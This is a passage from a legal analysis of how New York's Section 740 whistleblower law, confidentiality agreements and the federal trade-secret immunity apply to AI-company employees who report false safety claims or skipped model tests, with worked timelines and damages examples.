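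**Concealment or destruction of evidence.** This exception applies if the employee reasonably believes that telling the supervisor "would result in" concealment or destruction of evidence. The employee needs a reason to expect this from the particular supervisor, such as an earlier deletion or an instruction to move a discussion to disappearing messages. It would not be enough alone that test logs are easy to delete or alter, since that is true at every software company. In Tipaldo's case, the officials allegedly backdated a memorandum to justify their purchase. Evidence of similar conduct at an AI company would strongly support using this exception.

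**Danger to a minor.** The employee need not notify the employer first if the practice "could reasonably be expected to lead to endangering the welfare of a minor". An employee who learns that managers have ignored evidence of a chatbot encouraging teenagers to harm themselves could rely on this exception, however the supervisor might respond. It is less clear that the exception covers catastrophic risk. A pandemic would endanger children, but so would almost any public danger, and a court would probably want a closer connection to minors.

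The physical harm exception applies if the employee reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to physical harm to someone. A supervisor's violent threats could support that belief, but the exception will rarely matter in a dispute about safety tests.

The exception most likely to help an AI employee applies when the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor "is already aware" of the practice "and will not correct" it. Companies often decide how to describe a test, or whether to release a model, in meetings and documents that managers approve. If the tester's manager read the test log and approved the false sentence anyway, the tester has good evidence that the manager knew.

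This exception is narrower than Gerald Hathaway, a lawyer quoted by SHRM, suggests when he says that because of it the notice rule "may as well not exist". A tester who discovers a mistake before anyone else cannot reasonably believe that the supervisor knows about it. A manager may know that the model has had more training but not that nobody repeated the test. Even a manager who knows everything might plan to fix the card before release. Evidence that the manager "will not correct" the problem usually comes from a refusal or a missed deadline, and often neither happens until the employee raises the concern.

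If the line manager knows and refuses to act but the head of safety has heard nothing, the company could argue that the tester should have told someone more senior. The statute's text favors the tester, since notice to one supervisor would have satisfied the rule and the exception refers to "the supervisor". A short email to the head of safety would avoid the dispute.

### Arguments over the rule

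The best reason for the rule is that a manager who learns of a mistake before release can correct the card or delay the model the same day, while the state has to establish what happened before it can act. DeGrasse's dissent in *Villarin* quotes an earlier description of the situation Section 740 was meant for, in which an employee at a hazardous site reports a danger, sees no action, and then goes to the authorities.

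Internal notice also filters out mistakes. Hathaway notes that an employee can reasonably suspect a violation and be wrong, and that a candid conversation may then settle the matter. For example, a tester who doesn't know why two versions of a model should score alike might learn the reason from a colleague. The rule also keeps sensitive details, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards, inside the company while it still has a chance to fix the problem. Whether the employee may give confidential documents to the state is a separate issue.

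However, the rule makes the employee easier to identify. A tester who has just raised a concern with a manager is the obvious suspect when the state contacts the company about it, even if the complaint to the Attorney General was anonymous.

Notice also gives a dishonest company time to rewrite records, agree on an explanation, or change its framework and then argue that the skipped test was no longer necessary. The concealment exception helps only an employee who expects this. An employee who misjudges the supervisor's intentions may lose protection for an accurate report.

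An employee who doesn't know the rule must still follow it, because ignorance isn't one of the exceptions. Employers must post a notice of employees' rights, and the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* reproduces the rule in full. New York State Assembly bill A. 7743 would have abolished the rule, while Senate bill S. 7453, introduced eight days later in April 2025, would have kept it and widened the definition of a supervisor.

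Requiring employees to tell the company first makes the most sense when managers don't know about the problem and the least when they caused it. The exceptions for concealment and for a supervisor who already knows cover many of the cases where managers caused the problem. But to rely on these exceptions, an employee has to predict what a manager will do, often within days and without a lawyer.

### A model due for release in ten days

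Suppose a large developer promises in its framework to repeat its biological-weapons test after substantial further training and before release. On Monday 1 March 2027, a tester in its New York office sees the draft system card for a model due for release on Thursday 11 March. The card gives an earlier version's test result as the new model's, and nobody has scheduled a repeat test.

| Date | What happens | Why it matters |
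|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | The tester emails their manager and the head of safety, describes the error and the missing test, and asks for a reply by Wednesday | Both recipients are supervisors, and the company's time to correct the problem begins |
| Wednesday 3 March | Nobody has replied, so the tester writes again and files the same account through the ethics hotline | The second attempt is further evidence of good faith |
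| Friday 5 March | The head of safety promises a repeat test by Tuesday, and the tester waits | The company appears to be using its opportunity |
| Tuesday 9 March | The head of safety says there will be no test and the card will go out unchanged; the tester refuses to approve it | The company knows and has refused to act, and the tester can refuse without giving further notice |
| Thursday 11 March | The company releases the model with the false card, and the tester reports to the Attorney General that afternoon | The company has broken its framework and published the statement after ten days' warning |

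By 9 March the tester has satisfied the notice rule, but a report that day could fail because the company may not have broken any law yet. A draft card is not a public statement, and the company still has two days to run the test. S. 7453 would have covered violations that "will occur", which suggests that its sponsors thought the current text did not cover them, or at least wanted to remove any doubt.

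The tester could argue on 9 March that the decision to publish a false card is already part of an unlawful practice. The danger ground would be better if the tester has specific facts to support it. The company could raise the same timing objection about the internal emails, so the tester should describe any such danger in the first email. If the tester knows only that the card contains the wrong result, waiting until 11 March gives the report a firmer legal basis, but the state then hears about the problem after the release.

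If the tester doesn't find the error until Wednesday 10 March, they should immediately email both supervisors and ask them to correct the card or postpone the release. If the company releases the model anyway, it can still correct the card online, so the tester would be wise to wait until Friday or Monday before going to the state, unless the company flatly refuses to correct it.

If the tester instead found that the model could attack hospital networks and that its safeguards didn't work, they could report to the state the same day under the danger exception. They should still email a supervisor just before they report, unless they expect the email to lead to concealment or physical harm. If a court later decided that the danger was not imminent, the tester could argue that the circumstances allowed only a few hours' notice.

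## Can a confidentiality agreement or trade-secret claim stop a report?

The tester who reports a false system card to the Attorney General has almost certainly signed a confidentiality agreement, but it probably won't stop the report. Courts are reluctant to enforce these agreements against people who tell the government about suspected lawbreaking, and a federal statute protects confidential reports of this kind from trade-secret claims. The tester has less protection if the report describes a danger but no violation, or if they copied files to support it.

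### What AI employees sign

A new employee at an AI company usually signs a confidentiality agreement covering most of what they will learn at work, including test results. A non-disparagement clause goes further and also bars criticism that reveals nothing secret. Companies tend to ask departing employees to agree to one, together with a release of legal claims. AI researchers also receive much of their pay as equity, meaning shares or similar units that vest (become the employee's own) over several years. If a company can cancel vested units, it can still put pressure on people who no longer work for it.

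OpenAI once sent departing staff a letter giving them 60 days to sign a general release if they wanted to keep their vested units (OpenAI, 2024). The release barred them from making disparaging statements to any third party and from disclosing "proprietary information", which included data, policies and operational procedures, without written consent from the chief operating officer. They also had to keep the release itself secret, and OpenAI could recover their equity if they broke the agreement.

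The release would have confused an employee who wanted to approach a regulator. One paragraph allowed them to give information to "any state or federal agency". But the confidentiality agreement they had signed on joining remained separately in force, and a cautious reader might doubt that the exception applied to that agreement.

Employees who signed the release also gave up whistleblowing claims over past conduct, which could have harmed some of them more than the secrecy terms did. If a company demotes a tester for reporting a concern, and the tester resigns and signs a similar release to keep their units, they probably lose their Section 740 claim over the demotion, because New York courts generally enforce a knowing release of past claims.

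### OpenAI's reversal and the SEC complaint

The Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed OpenAI's exit agreement in May 2024. It forbade former employees "for the rest of their lives, from criticizing their former employer", according to an extract posted by Willison (2024). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back vested equity and wouldn't do so. He also denied knowing about the provision, in a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. According to Business Insider, Vox then reported that in April 2023 Altman had signed incorporation documents for the company that handled employees' equity, and that these documents gave it wide powers over that equity. His signature doesn't prove that he had noticed those passages.

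On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also released them from their non-disparagement clauses unless the clause was mutual. According to Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the blog OnLabor, former employee Daniel Kokotajlo had spoken out even though OpenAI initially tied about $1.7 million of his equity to a non-disparagement agreement.

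The reversal left confidentiality agreements in place. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, said staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Hilton had just signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement clauses against people who raise concerns about risk. AI News' *AI pioneers turn whistleblowers demand safeguards* reports that the signatories also wanted protection for employees who share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

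In July, one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate. Their lawyers listed four alleged violations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

- non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC;
- a requirement to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities;
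- a duty to keep secret agreements that themselves violated securities law;
- a waiver of the payments Congress created to encourage whistleblowers.

These were one side's allegations. The first fits the exit release poorly because the release contained an exception for government agencies, though the complaint was about OpenAI's employment agreements more generally. The second and fourth are easier to match to the release's text. Senator Charles Grassley followed up in August with a letter asking Altman whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and how many employees had sought to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023 (Grassley, 2024).

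### What developers' reporting policies now provide

OpenAI published its internal whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and need not tell the company first. The policy covers good-faith concerns about AI safety even where nobody has broken a law, so it would cover a researcher who thinks a new model is too dangerous to release. Section 740 probably does not protect that researcher. In a statement published with the policy, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its agreements still prohibit employees from revealing trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures.

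A New York employee who relies on this policy and goes straight to the Attorney General breaks Section 740's employer-notice rule and may lose the statute's protection. They could argue that the company waived notice by telling staff it was unnecessary. No New York court appears to have decided whether an employer can waive the rule, so emailing a supervisor first is still safer.

The employee might also sue on the policy itself as a contract. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports AI insiders, doubts that this would work. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), it calls the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer, but warns that standard at-will disclaimers usually leave management free to act as it likes. New York law supports that warning. In *Lobosco v. New York Telephone Company/NYNEX* (2001), an employee relied on a company manual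 that promised protection from reprisals. The Court of Appeals rejected the contract claim because the manual also said it was not a contract.

Anthropic makes a narrower promise that covers public criticism. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. Any non-disparagement clause it offers must allow people to raise such concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. A former employee could therefore criticise Anthropic's safety practices in a newspaper interview without breaching such a clause, but would still have to keep confidential information out of it. Anthropic also has a policy against retaliation for reports that it has breached its scaling policy. According to AIWI, that anti-retaliation policy, as first published, did not cover all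 violations of law. As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not yet published whistleblowing policies.

If a large developer put a voluntary promise about employee agreements in its frontier AI framework, the RAISE Act would make the promise binding.

### What Section 740 does about contracts

Section 740 has no clause that voids a secrecy agreement. California's SB 53, by contrast, expressly covers contracts as well as company policies. New York's legislature has written such clauses for other subjects. For example, General Obligations Law Section 5-336 voids some employment terms that would stop workers from disclosing facts about future discrimination claims, unless the agreement tells them they may still speak to bodies such as the police and the Attorney General. Section 5-336 does not cover disclosures about safety tests.

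Section 740 limits how a company can use a confidentiality agreement. The text published by the New York State Senate defines retaliatory action to include an adverse action to "threaten" or "penalize" a current or former employee for exercising rights under the section. A letter threatening to sue an employee for writing to the Attorney General seems to fit both words, and so does the lawsuit itself.

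The company would answer that it has a right to sue over a broken contract. Federal judges have been most willing to find retaliation where the employer's case was baseless. In *Torres v. Gristede's Operating Corp.* (2008), a wage case, the federal court in Manhattan treated a supermarket company's baseless counterclaims against its employees as retaliation. An AI company's claim would be harder to call baseless if the tester had also sent files to a friend. If the company sued only over the tester's protected report, it would be asking a court to punish what Section 740 allows.

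### When courts refuse to enforce secrecy

A court can refuse to enforce a contract term that conflicts with public policy. New York judges do this sparingly because they generally hold people to what they sign, but agreements to hide lawbreaking from the government are among the clearest cases for refusal.

In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), a federal appeals court in Boston held that a company could not use settlement agreements to stop employees from communicating with the federal agency responsible for workplace discrimination. The agreements barred employees from helping the agency, which was investigating sexual harassment at the company. The court weighed the public's interest in the investigation against the company's interest in settling disputes privately. In *Chambers v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1995), a discrimination case about whether former employees could talk to the lawyers suing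 their old company, the federal court in Manhattan similarly held that an agreement to conceal facts about possible violations of federal law was against public policy, at least in that setting.

An SEC rule forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to its staff, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for requiring witnesses in internal investigations to sign a statement that they could face discipline for discussing the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no employee whom the statement had silenced. The rule would help an AI employee who reports to the SEC that their company made a false safety claim to investors, but it covers only communications with the SEC.

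The reasoning in *Astra* applies well to the RAISE Act, though the company would point out that all of these authorities concern federal law. The Attorney General cannot tell from a system card that nobody tested the released model, and nearly everyone who knows has signed a confidentiality agreement. If those agreements barred reports to the state, the ban on false statements would be very hard to enforce. The company would also argue that an AI developer's secrets are unusually valuable, but a confidential report to the Attorney General does little damage to the company's legitimate secrets.

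This defense doesn't depend on Section 740, so a tester who failed to notify a supervisor might have no remedy for being fired but still defeat a lawsuit for breach of contract. The defense would be much weaker for someone who gave the same information to a newspaper, because a company can protect its secrets from the public without hiding anything from law enforcement.

### The federal trade-secret immunity

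A company can also sue for misuse of a trade secret, which is valuable information that it takes reasonable steps to keep from competitors. A training method would often qualify. The fact that a company skipped a safety test is probably not a trade secret, but a report explaining why the test mattered might include details that are.

Congress dealt with such claims in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Stephen Kohn, the lawyer who later represented the OpenAI complainants, welcomed it because retaliatory countersuits "were becoming a favorite tool" for silencing whistleblowers, as quoted in Whistleblower Network News' *Whistleblowers Win Big in the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2016). The relevant provision, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), appears in GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It gives an individual immunity from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade-secret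 law for a disclosure that meets three conditions:

- the person makes it in confidence;
- it goes, directly or indirectly, to a federal, state or local government official, or to an attorney;
- its sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The tester's report to the Attorney General should qualify for the immunity, as should an earlier conversation with a lawyer about whether the card breaks the law. The immunity does not require the person reporting to notify the employer first. It also protects any "individual", so the biologist at the Brooklyn testing firm and the tester in San Francisco can use it even if Section 740 does not cover them. A separate rule lets an employee who sues for retaliation use the secret in court if they file any document containing it under seal and otherwise disclose it only under a court order.

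A company might use the word "solely" to argue that the immunity does not protect an employee who sent the same material to a campaign group, because the employee wanted publicity as well as enforcement. The immunity also applies only to "trade secret law", so its wording does not cover a claim for breach of a confidentiality agreement. An employee facing that claim would have to rely on public policy or Section 740.

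Any contract between an employer and an employee about confidential information must mention the immunity or refer to a policy document that explains how to report suspected violations. If a company leaves this out, it can still sue the employee, but it cannot recover extra damages or legal fees under the federal act.

### A report of danger that alleges no violation

The trade-secret immunity requires a suspected violation of law, so unlike Section 740, it doesn't cover a report based only on danger. An employee could therefore have a good claim for wrongful dismissal and still face a trade-secret lawsuit over the same report. The signatories of the 2024 open letter complained of this general problem, writing that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*).

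The employee can reduce the risk by leaving the secrets out. A report can state that a model guided untrained people through a hazardous procedure, and that the company will release the model on Thursday, without explaining how the company built it. A lawyer may also find a possible violation that the employee missed, such as a misleading sentence in the system card. The immunity requires only that the employee suspect a violation, so an honest doubt about that sentence may be enough. But an employee who privately thinks the company has obeyed the law can't gain immunity by citing a statute.

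Criminal prosecution is less likely. The main federal offense of trade-secret theft carries up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors must prove that the person intended to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. A person who only wants the state to stop a dangerous release doesn't have that intent.

### Copying files

Describing a test result only discloses information, but an employee who copies the test log onto a personal drive has also taken company property. Section 740 does not address such copying, and the company can fire the employee and claim that the copying was the reason. Even OpenAI's policy treats taking documents outside its IT system as theft "unless protected by law", so the employee has to work out what the law protects.

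The federal immunity covers "the disclosure" of a trade secret but does not mention acquiring one, and it does not protect unlawful access. Pepper Hamilton (2019), a law firm's note for employers, describes a hypothetical employee who cites the immunity to justify keeping the company's files. Timothy Loftus made a similar argument in *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), after he took boxes of documents from his employer, an insurance company, and gave them to his lawyer. The federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the insurer's claim at the outset because it didn't yet have the facts to decide whether he met the immunity's conditions. It also ordered him to return the documents.

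Courts usually look at what the employee took and why. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance Co.* (2008), a discrimination case, a federal appeals court considered how the employee got the documents, who received them, what they contained and why the employee handed them over. It also considered the employer's privacy policy and whether the employee could have preserved the evidence without violating it. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), another federal appeals court ruled against an employee who had copied almost 11 gigabytes of data before leaving. The judges saw some merit in an exception for whistleblowers, but thought anyone relying on it would have to show why taking the documents was reasonably necessary. Neither case binds New York courts, though both are likely to influence them.

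Under these cases, the tester would have a strong defense for sharing an email in which a manager admits that nobody repeated the biological-weapons test. The email is short and directly relevant, the tester received it in the course of their work, and it would be of little use to a competitor. If the tester forwards it only to a lawyer or the Attorney General, the company will struggle to show much harm. The tester would have a much weaker defense for sharing a complete archive of the testing team's messages, since most of them would be unrelated to the false card.

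Hazardous test data needs more care. A transcript in which a model explains how to grow a pathogen may be strong evidence, but if a tester keeps a copy on a home computer, an attacker who breaks in could use it. The tester can instead give the state the date of the test, the name of the file and a description that omits the instructions. Investigators can then demand the original from the company and arrange to store it safely.

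An employee probably has no good reason to copy model weights for a report. The weights would not show whether a sentence in a system card was true, and a thief who obtained them could run the model without the company's safeguards. Developers also restrict access to them. Anthropic's (2026) planned security measures include approval by more than one person, temporary permissions and hardware authentication. An employee who got around such controls would probably fall within the immunity's exclusion for unlawful access. They might also violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that the Act applies to people who enter parts of a computer system that are off limits to them.

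### Taking back equity

If a company cancels a former employee's vested shares because they reported a false system card to the Attorney General, it has probably retaliated under Section 740. The law's definition of retaliation includes adverse actions that "penalize" a "former employee", and losing shares worth hundreds of thousands of dollars is a penalty in the ordinary sense of the word.

The company could point out that the definition's example about former employees mentions actions that would harm their "current or future employment", and cancelling shares does not affect anyone's next job. But the legislature introduced the examples with the word "including", and the general words before it are broad enough to cover money. The company might also cite *Morris v. Schroder Capital Management* (2006), in which the Court of Appeals discussed when an employee who resigns and joins a competitor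 can forfeit deferred pay. Courts in that line of cases treat the employee as having chosen between the money and the new job. A court should be less willing to make someone choose between their money and a report that a statute protects.

The same reasoning could apply to a company that lets other former employees sell shares in a buyback but excludes the one who reported it. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell any other way, so being excluded may cost the former employee almost as much as having the shares cancelled.

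Exit terms like OpenAI's in 2024 are harder to attack under Section 740 when the company imposes them on everyone. An employee who has made no report and loses equity for refusing to sign has not lost it because of a protected act. The claim is stronger if the company demands silence only from a tester who complained, or if, soon after learning of the report, it reminds that tester that it can cancel their equity units. Section 740's definition of retaliatory action includes threats, even if the company never carries them out.

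The company that controls the equity may also be separate from the employer. OpenAI's exit letter referred to units in Aestas Management Company, whose manager had powers under its own agreement. Section 740 covers action by an employer "or his or her agent", so a former employee would have to show that the equity company was acting for the employer when it cancelled the units. An email from the employer's legal department asking for the cancellation would be good evidence.

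## What must a punished employee prove, and what can be recovered?

An employee who wins under Section 740 can recover lost pay, legal costs and sometimes punitive damages. But the employee must show that the company punished them because of a protected report, and the company will nearly always give another reason. Suppose the tester reports the false system card to the Attorney General on 11 March 2027, and on 1 April the company fires them, citing poor performance.

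### The elements of a claim

Judge Natasha Merle listed the usual elements of a retaliation claim in the Eastern District of New York's *Pardo v. Tomas Infernuso DVM, P.C* (2024):

1. The employee did something that the law protects.
2. The employer knew about it.
3. The employer took a retaliatory action.
4. The protected act caused that action.

The list comes from cases under Title VII, the main federal law against workplace discrimination. Federal judges often use those cases for Section 740 too, although one decision Merle cited merely assumed that they apply. Mariana Pardo, a veterinarian, alleged that an animal hospital fired her after she complained about unlicensed staff giving medicines and the handling of fentanyl. Merle let all her retaliation claims go ahead.

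Three of the tester's acts may be protected: the email to supervisors on 1 March, the refusal to approve the card on 9 March and the report on 11 March. If the company shows that one cannot support the claim, the others still could.

An anonymous complaint to the state can make the second element harder for the tester to prove, because managers may be able to deny knowing who made it. The internal email avoids this problem by showing that two supervisors knew of the tester's objection.

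Companies also argue that the person who made the decision didn't know about the employee's complaint. BlackRock said its interim chief marketing officer had signed off on Hamdan Azhar's dismissal, and Azhar hadn't alleged that the officer knew of his complaint. Justice Goetz still let the claim continue, according to the New York Supreme Court decision. The supervisor who had heard the complaint also told Azhar why he was losing his job.

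An employee can prove indirectly that the employer knew about the report. Lili Hutchison, a laboratory worker at a Brooklyn hospital, reported unsafe testing to state regulators. She testified that the head of her department said in a meeting, "I know who put the complaint in," and referred to her. In *Hutchison v New York City Health & Hosps. Corp* (2025), Justice Katherine Levine of the New York Supreme Court refused to dismiss Hutchison's claim under Section 741, the law for health care workers.

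Firing is plainly retaliatory action. Under Merle, a milder measure also counts if it might well have dissuaded a reasonable worker from complaining. Barring a tester from every unreleased model could meet that test even if their salary stayed the same, because it would take away most of their work.

### Timing and other evidence of cause

A short gap between report and punishment is often enough to start a case. According to Pospis Law, the company in *Ophir v. Koneksa Health* fired the employee less than a month after his complaint, and the court found that sufficient at the opening stage. Azhar lost his job after a week. The tester's three-week gap should also be enough.

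Longer gaps between a complaint and a firing need an explanation. Noah Ramos complained to his superiors at Deutsche Bank in November and December 2023, and the bank fired him in late March. The bank cited federal decisions under which even two or three months can be too long without other evidence. Justice Goetz of the New York Supreme Court accepted the claim because Ramos alleged that the bank had started looking for a pretext in January.

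*Accettola v. He* shows how much harder causation is to prove at trial. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, Danielle Accettola was fired more than three months after her last complaint. Nobody had told her that the complaints were the reason, and the owner offered her a consulting job the day she was fired. She had also objected bluntly to the owner's plans for years without punishment. Judge Liman found that she had not proved causation, although her claim had already failed under the old text of Section 740.

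A history of unpunished objections could weaken a safety tester's case, because testers criticise their employers' products as part of the job. The company could say that it had tolerated the tester's criticism for years and had no reason to stop tolerating it. The tester could answer that this was the first time they had taken the criticism to the state.

Hostile remarks help an employee's case. In the Chartwell Pharmaceuticals case, a federal judge relied partly on an allegation that someone had told the executive to "mind his own business", according to Bloomberg Law. A good performance review from February would also help the tester, as would evidence that colleagues with worse reviews kept their jobs.

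### When the company has another reason

Section 740, as published by the New York State Senate, gives an employer a defense if it acted on "grounds other than the employee's exercise of any rights" under the section. This protects a company that fired the tester only for poor work. The defense is harder to apply if the company had mixed reasons, for example if managers also learned that the tester had copied an archive of colleagues' messages, and were angry about both the copying and the report.

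No leading New York decision appears to settle what the tester must then prove. Section 740 forbids retaliation "because" of a protected act, and federal courts usually read that word to require but-for causation. Under that test, the tester wins if the company would not have fired them without the report, even if the copying contributed, but loses if the company would have fired them for the copying alone.

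The tester could argue that a dismissal made partly because of the report did not rest on "grounds other than" the report, so the company has no defense. That standard would be easier for the tester to meet, but the legislature left the words "a motivating factor" out of the 2021 reform, which suggests that it didn't intend a standard that generous.

It is also unclear who has the burden of proof. In a Title VII case, the employee first offers some evidence of retaliation, and the employer then gives a legitimate reason for its action. The employee must prove that this reason is a pretext, and the employer never has to prove that it was the real one. Section 740, however, calls the employer's other grounds "a defense", and defendants normally have to prove their defenses. The tester should argue that the employer has the burden but prepare to prove causation anyway.

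Whether a case is in state or federal court can affect an employer's chances of winning without a trial. In *Hutchison*, Levine applied the state rule that an employer cannot win this way by pointing to gaps in the employee's evidence. In another Section 741 case, excerpted by Leagle, a respiratory therapist said that a hospital had fired her for complaining to the state health department. The court denied the hospital's motion because the hospital had not first shown that it acted without a retaliatory motive. Federal courts let an employer point to missing evidence, and a California company can often move a New York employee's lawsuit to federal court.

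Some federal whistleblower laws have a test that is much easier for employees to meet. In *Ziparo v. CSX Transportation* (2025), a railway safety case, the Second Circuit held that the employee need not prove a retaliatory motive, only that the report was a contributing factor in the firing. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway (Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog, 2025). Section 740 has no similar wording.

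### What a court can order

A court can order the employer to reinstate an employee who wins, in the same or an equivalent job with full benefits and seniority, or to provide front pay (money for future lost earnings) instead. It can also issue an injunction and order the employer to pay compensation for lost wages, benefits and "other remuneration", legal costs including attorney's fees, and a civil penalty of up to $10,000. If the violation was willful, malicious or wanton, the court can add punitive damages.

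Section 740 doesn't specify whether the civil penalty goes to the employee or the state. It offers no reward for reporting, so a tester whose information led to a $1 million RAISE Act penalty couldn't claim any of that money under Section 740.

Section 740 doesn't provide compensation for emotional distress. Accettola brought a separate claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, but Liman rejected it. The claim requires extreme and outrageous conduct, and a firing by telephone did not qualify. She also had no medical evidence and had testified that she relaxed in normal ways, such as taking Tylenol.

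Under the two-year limit, the tester would have until 1 April 2029 to sue. If the company had also suspended them on 15 March, the deadline for challenging the suspension would come first. The tester should also check their employment contract for a shorter deadline, because New York lets parties agree to one in writing and courts have enforced six-month limits in employment cases.

A court can order the employee to pay the company's legal fees, but only if the lawsuit was "without basis in law or in fact". A tester who invented a concern after a bad review would be at risk, but one who had a plausible concern and lost because the jury believed the company's explanation should be fairly safe.

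### An example with numbers

Suppose the tester earned $400,000 a year plus benefits worth $40,000. They also held 8,000 unvested equity units worth $300 each, which would have vested in equal quarterly instalments over the next two years. After nine months without work, the tester joins another company for $350,000 a year, the same benefits, and equity worth $400,000 a year. A court rules exactly two years after the firing.

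| | Old job, 24 months | New job, 15 months | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $800,000 | $437,500 | $362,500 |
| Benefits | $80,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Equity | $2,400,000 | $500,000 | $1,900,000 |
| Total | $3,280,000 | $987,500 | $2,292,500 |

If the court added the maximum civil penalty and a year of front pay for the $50,000 difference in salary, the tester would receive $2,352,500 plus legal fees.

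More than four-fifths of the loss is equity, and the tester can't be sure of recovering it. "Other remuneration" seems broad enough to include equity that would have vested. The company would reply that, under its grant agreement, unvested units lapse when employment ends for any reason. The tester has the better argument, because the employment ended only as a result of the company's violation, but no leading decision on Section 740 settles the point. If equity is excluded from both sides of the calculation, the loss falls to $392,500.

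The price of the units is uncertain as well. In contract cases, New York courts usually value shares at the date of the breach, but it isn't clear whether a court would use the firing date or each vesting date here. The total loss would be $3,492,500 if the units averaged $450 on the vesting dates, or $1,092,500 if they averaged $150. Units in a private company may have no market price, in which case both sides would need experts to estimate their value.

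The company would also dispute how long the tester was out of work. New York courts generally subtract what a dismissed employee could have earned with reasonable effort. Accettola didn't begin looking for a job until the summer after her November firing. If the tester could have started the new job after three months instead of nine, the loss would drop by $395,000 to $1,897,500.

Section 740 has no formula for punitive damages, and a manager's honest misunderstanding of the law probably wouldn't justify them. An instruction to invent performance problems would strongly support them.

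A ruling will probably take more than two years. Hutchison sued in November 2013, and her case had not gone to trial by June 2025. Most employees cannot wait that long, so many would settle for much less than the figures above.

### The bill to change the test and the remedies

S. 7453, a state Senate bill from April 2025, would make Section 740 claims easier to win and increase what employees can recover. It would remove the employer's defense and let an employee establish a violation by proving that the report was a motivating factor. Pospis Law's *Retaliation Claim Survives Summary Judgment Against Equinox* (2024) quotes a court's explanation, from another kind of case, that an employee can meet this test by proving that the employer's reasons were not the only ones, without proving them false.

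The company could still limit what it pays by proving that it would have taken the same action anyway. The tester who copied messages might then recover legal fees, the civil penalty and punitive damages, but not lost pay or reinstatement.

The bill would also add damages for emotional distress, and liquidated damages equal to the employee's compensation unless the employer acted in good faith. In the example above, liquidated damages would double the recovery for the $2,292,500 loss to $4,585,000. The bill is less clear about an employer that proves it would have taken the same action anyway. It still allows liquidated damages in that case, but measures them by compensation the employee can no longer receive.

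S. 7453 went to the Senate Labor Committee on introduction. It does not appear to have passed, and the current text of Section 740 contains none of its changes. The related Assembly bill, A. 7743, went back to the Assembly's labor committee on 7 January 2026, the last action recorded in BillTrack50's *NY A07743* (2025). If the bills do not pass by the end of the 2025–2026 session, they will lapse, and sponsors would probably have to reintroduce them in 2027.

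### Does the RAISE Act bar the lawsuit?

A company might argue that the tester cannot sue because the RAISE Act denies a private right of action. Section 1427 of the bill published by the New York State Senate provides that nothing in the act creates a private right of action "associated with violations of this article". The company would say that the tester's lawsuit is associated with a violation.

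This argument should fail. Section 1427 prevents courts from finding a new right to sue in the RAISE Act, but the tester's right to sue comes from Section 740. The tester also seeks compensation for a different wrong, the loss of a job, and need not prove that the company violated the RAISE Act. Section 740 would protect few reports if it covered only laws that employees could enforce themselves.

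The act's saving clause, which preserves existing rights and remedies, also supports the tester. The company could reply that the clause literally concerns the act's "duties and obligations", and that denying a private right is neither. But it would be odd for the legislature to preserve existing remedies in one section and then remove one three sections later without saying so.

### Arbitration agreements

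Many employment contracts require arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the court. Section 740 entitles both sides to a jury trial but does not mention arbitration. The tester could argue that the legislature added the jury right in the 2021 reform because it wanted ordinary people to decide these cases.

That argument would probably lose. The Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to enforce most arbitration agreements and overrides state laws that single them out. New York tried to ban mandatory arbitration of discrimination claims, and federal judges in Manhattan have held that the federal act overrides the ban. A general right to a jury is a weaker basis for avoiding arbitration than an express ban. The tester would do better to argue that the agreement doesn't cover the claim, or that they never validly accepted it.

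An arbitrator can still apply Section 740 and award the same kinds of relief as a court, unless the arbitration agreement validly limits them. But the hearing is usually private, and the losing side has a very limited right to appeal. Other employees at AI companies also couldn't learn from a private award how the statute applies to them.

An arbitration agreement doesn't bind the Attorney General, who never signed it. In *People v. Coventry First* (2009), the Court of Appeals let the Attorney General sue a company to seek relief for people who had agreed to arbitrate.

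### Can the Attorney General sue over retaliation?

Section 740 authorizes the employee to sue and does not mention the Attorney General. However, Executive Law Section 63(12) allows the Attorney General to sue a business for repeated or persistent illegal conduct, which could include retaliation. Firing one tester might not qualify, but firing two probably would, because the law defines "repeated" to include conduct that affects more than one person.

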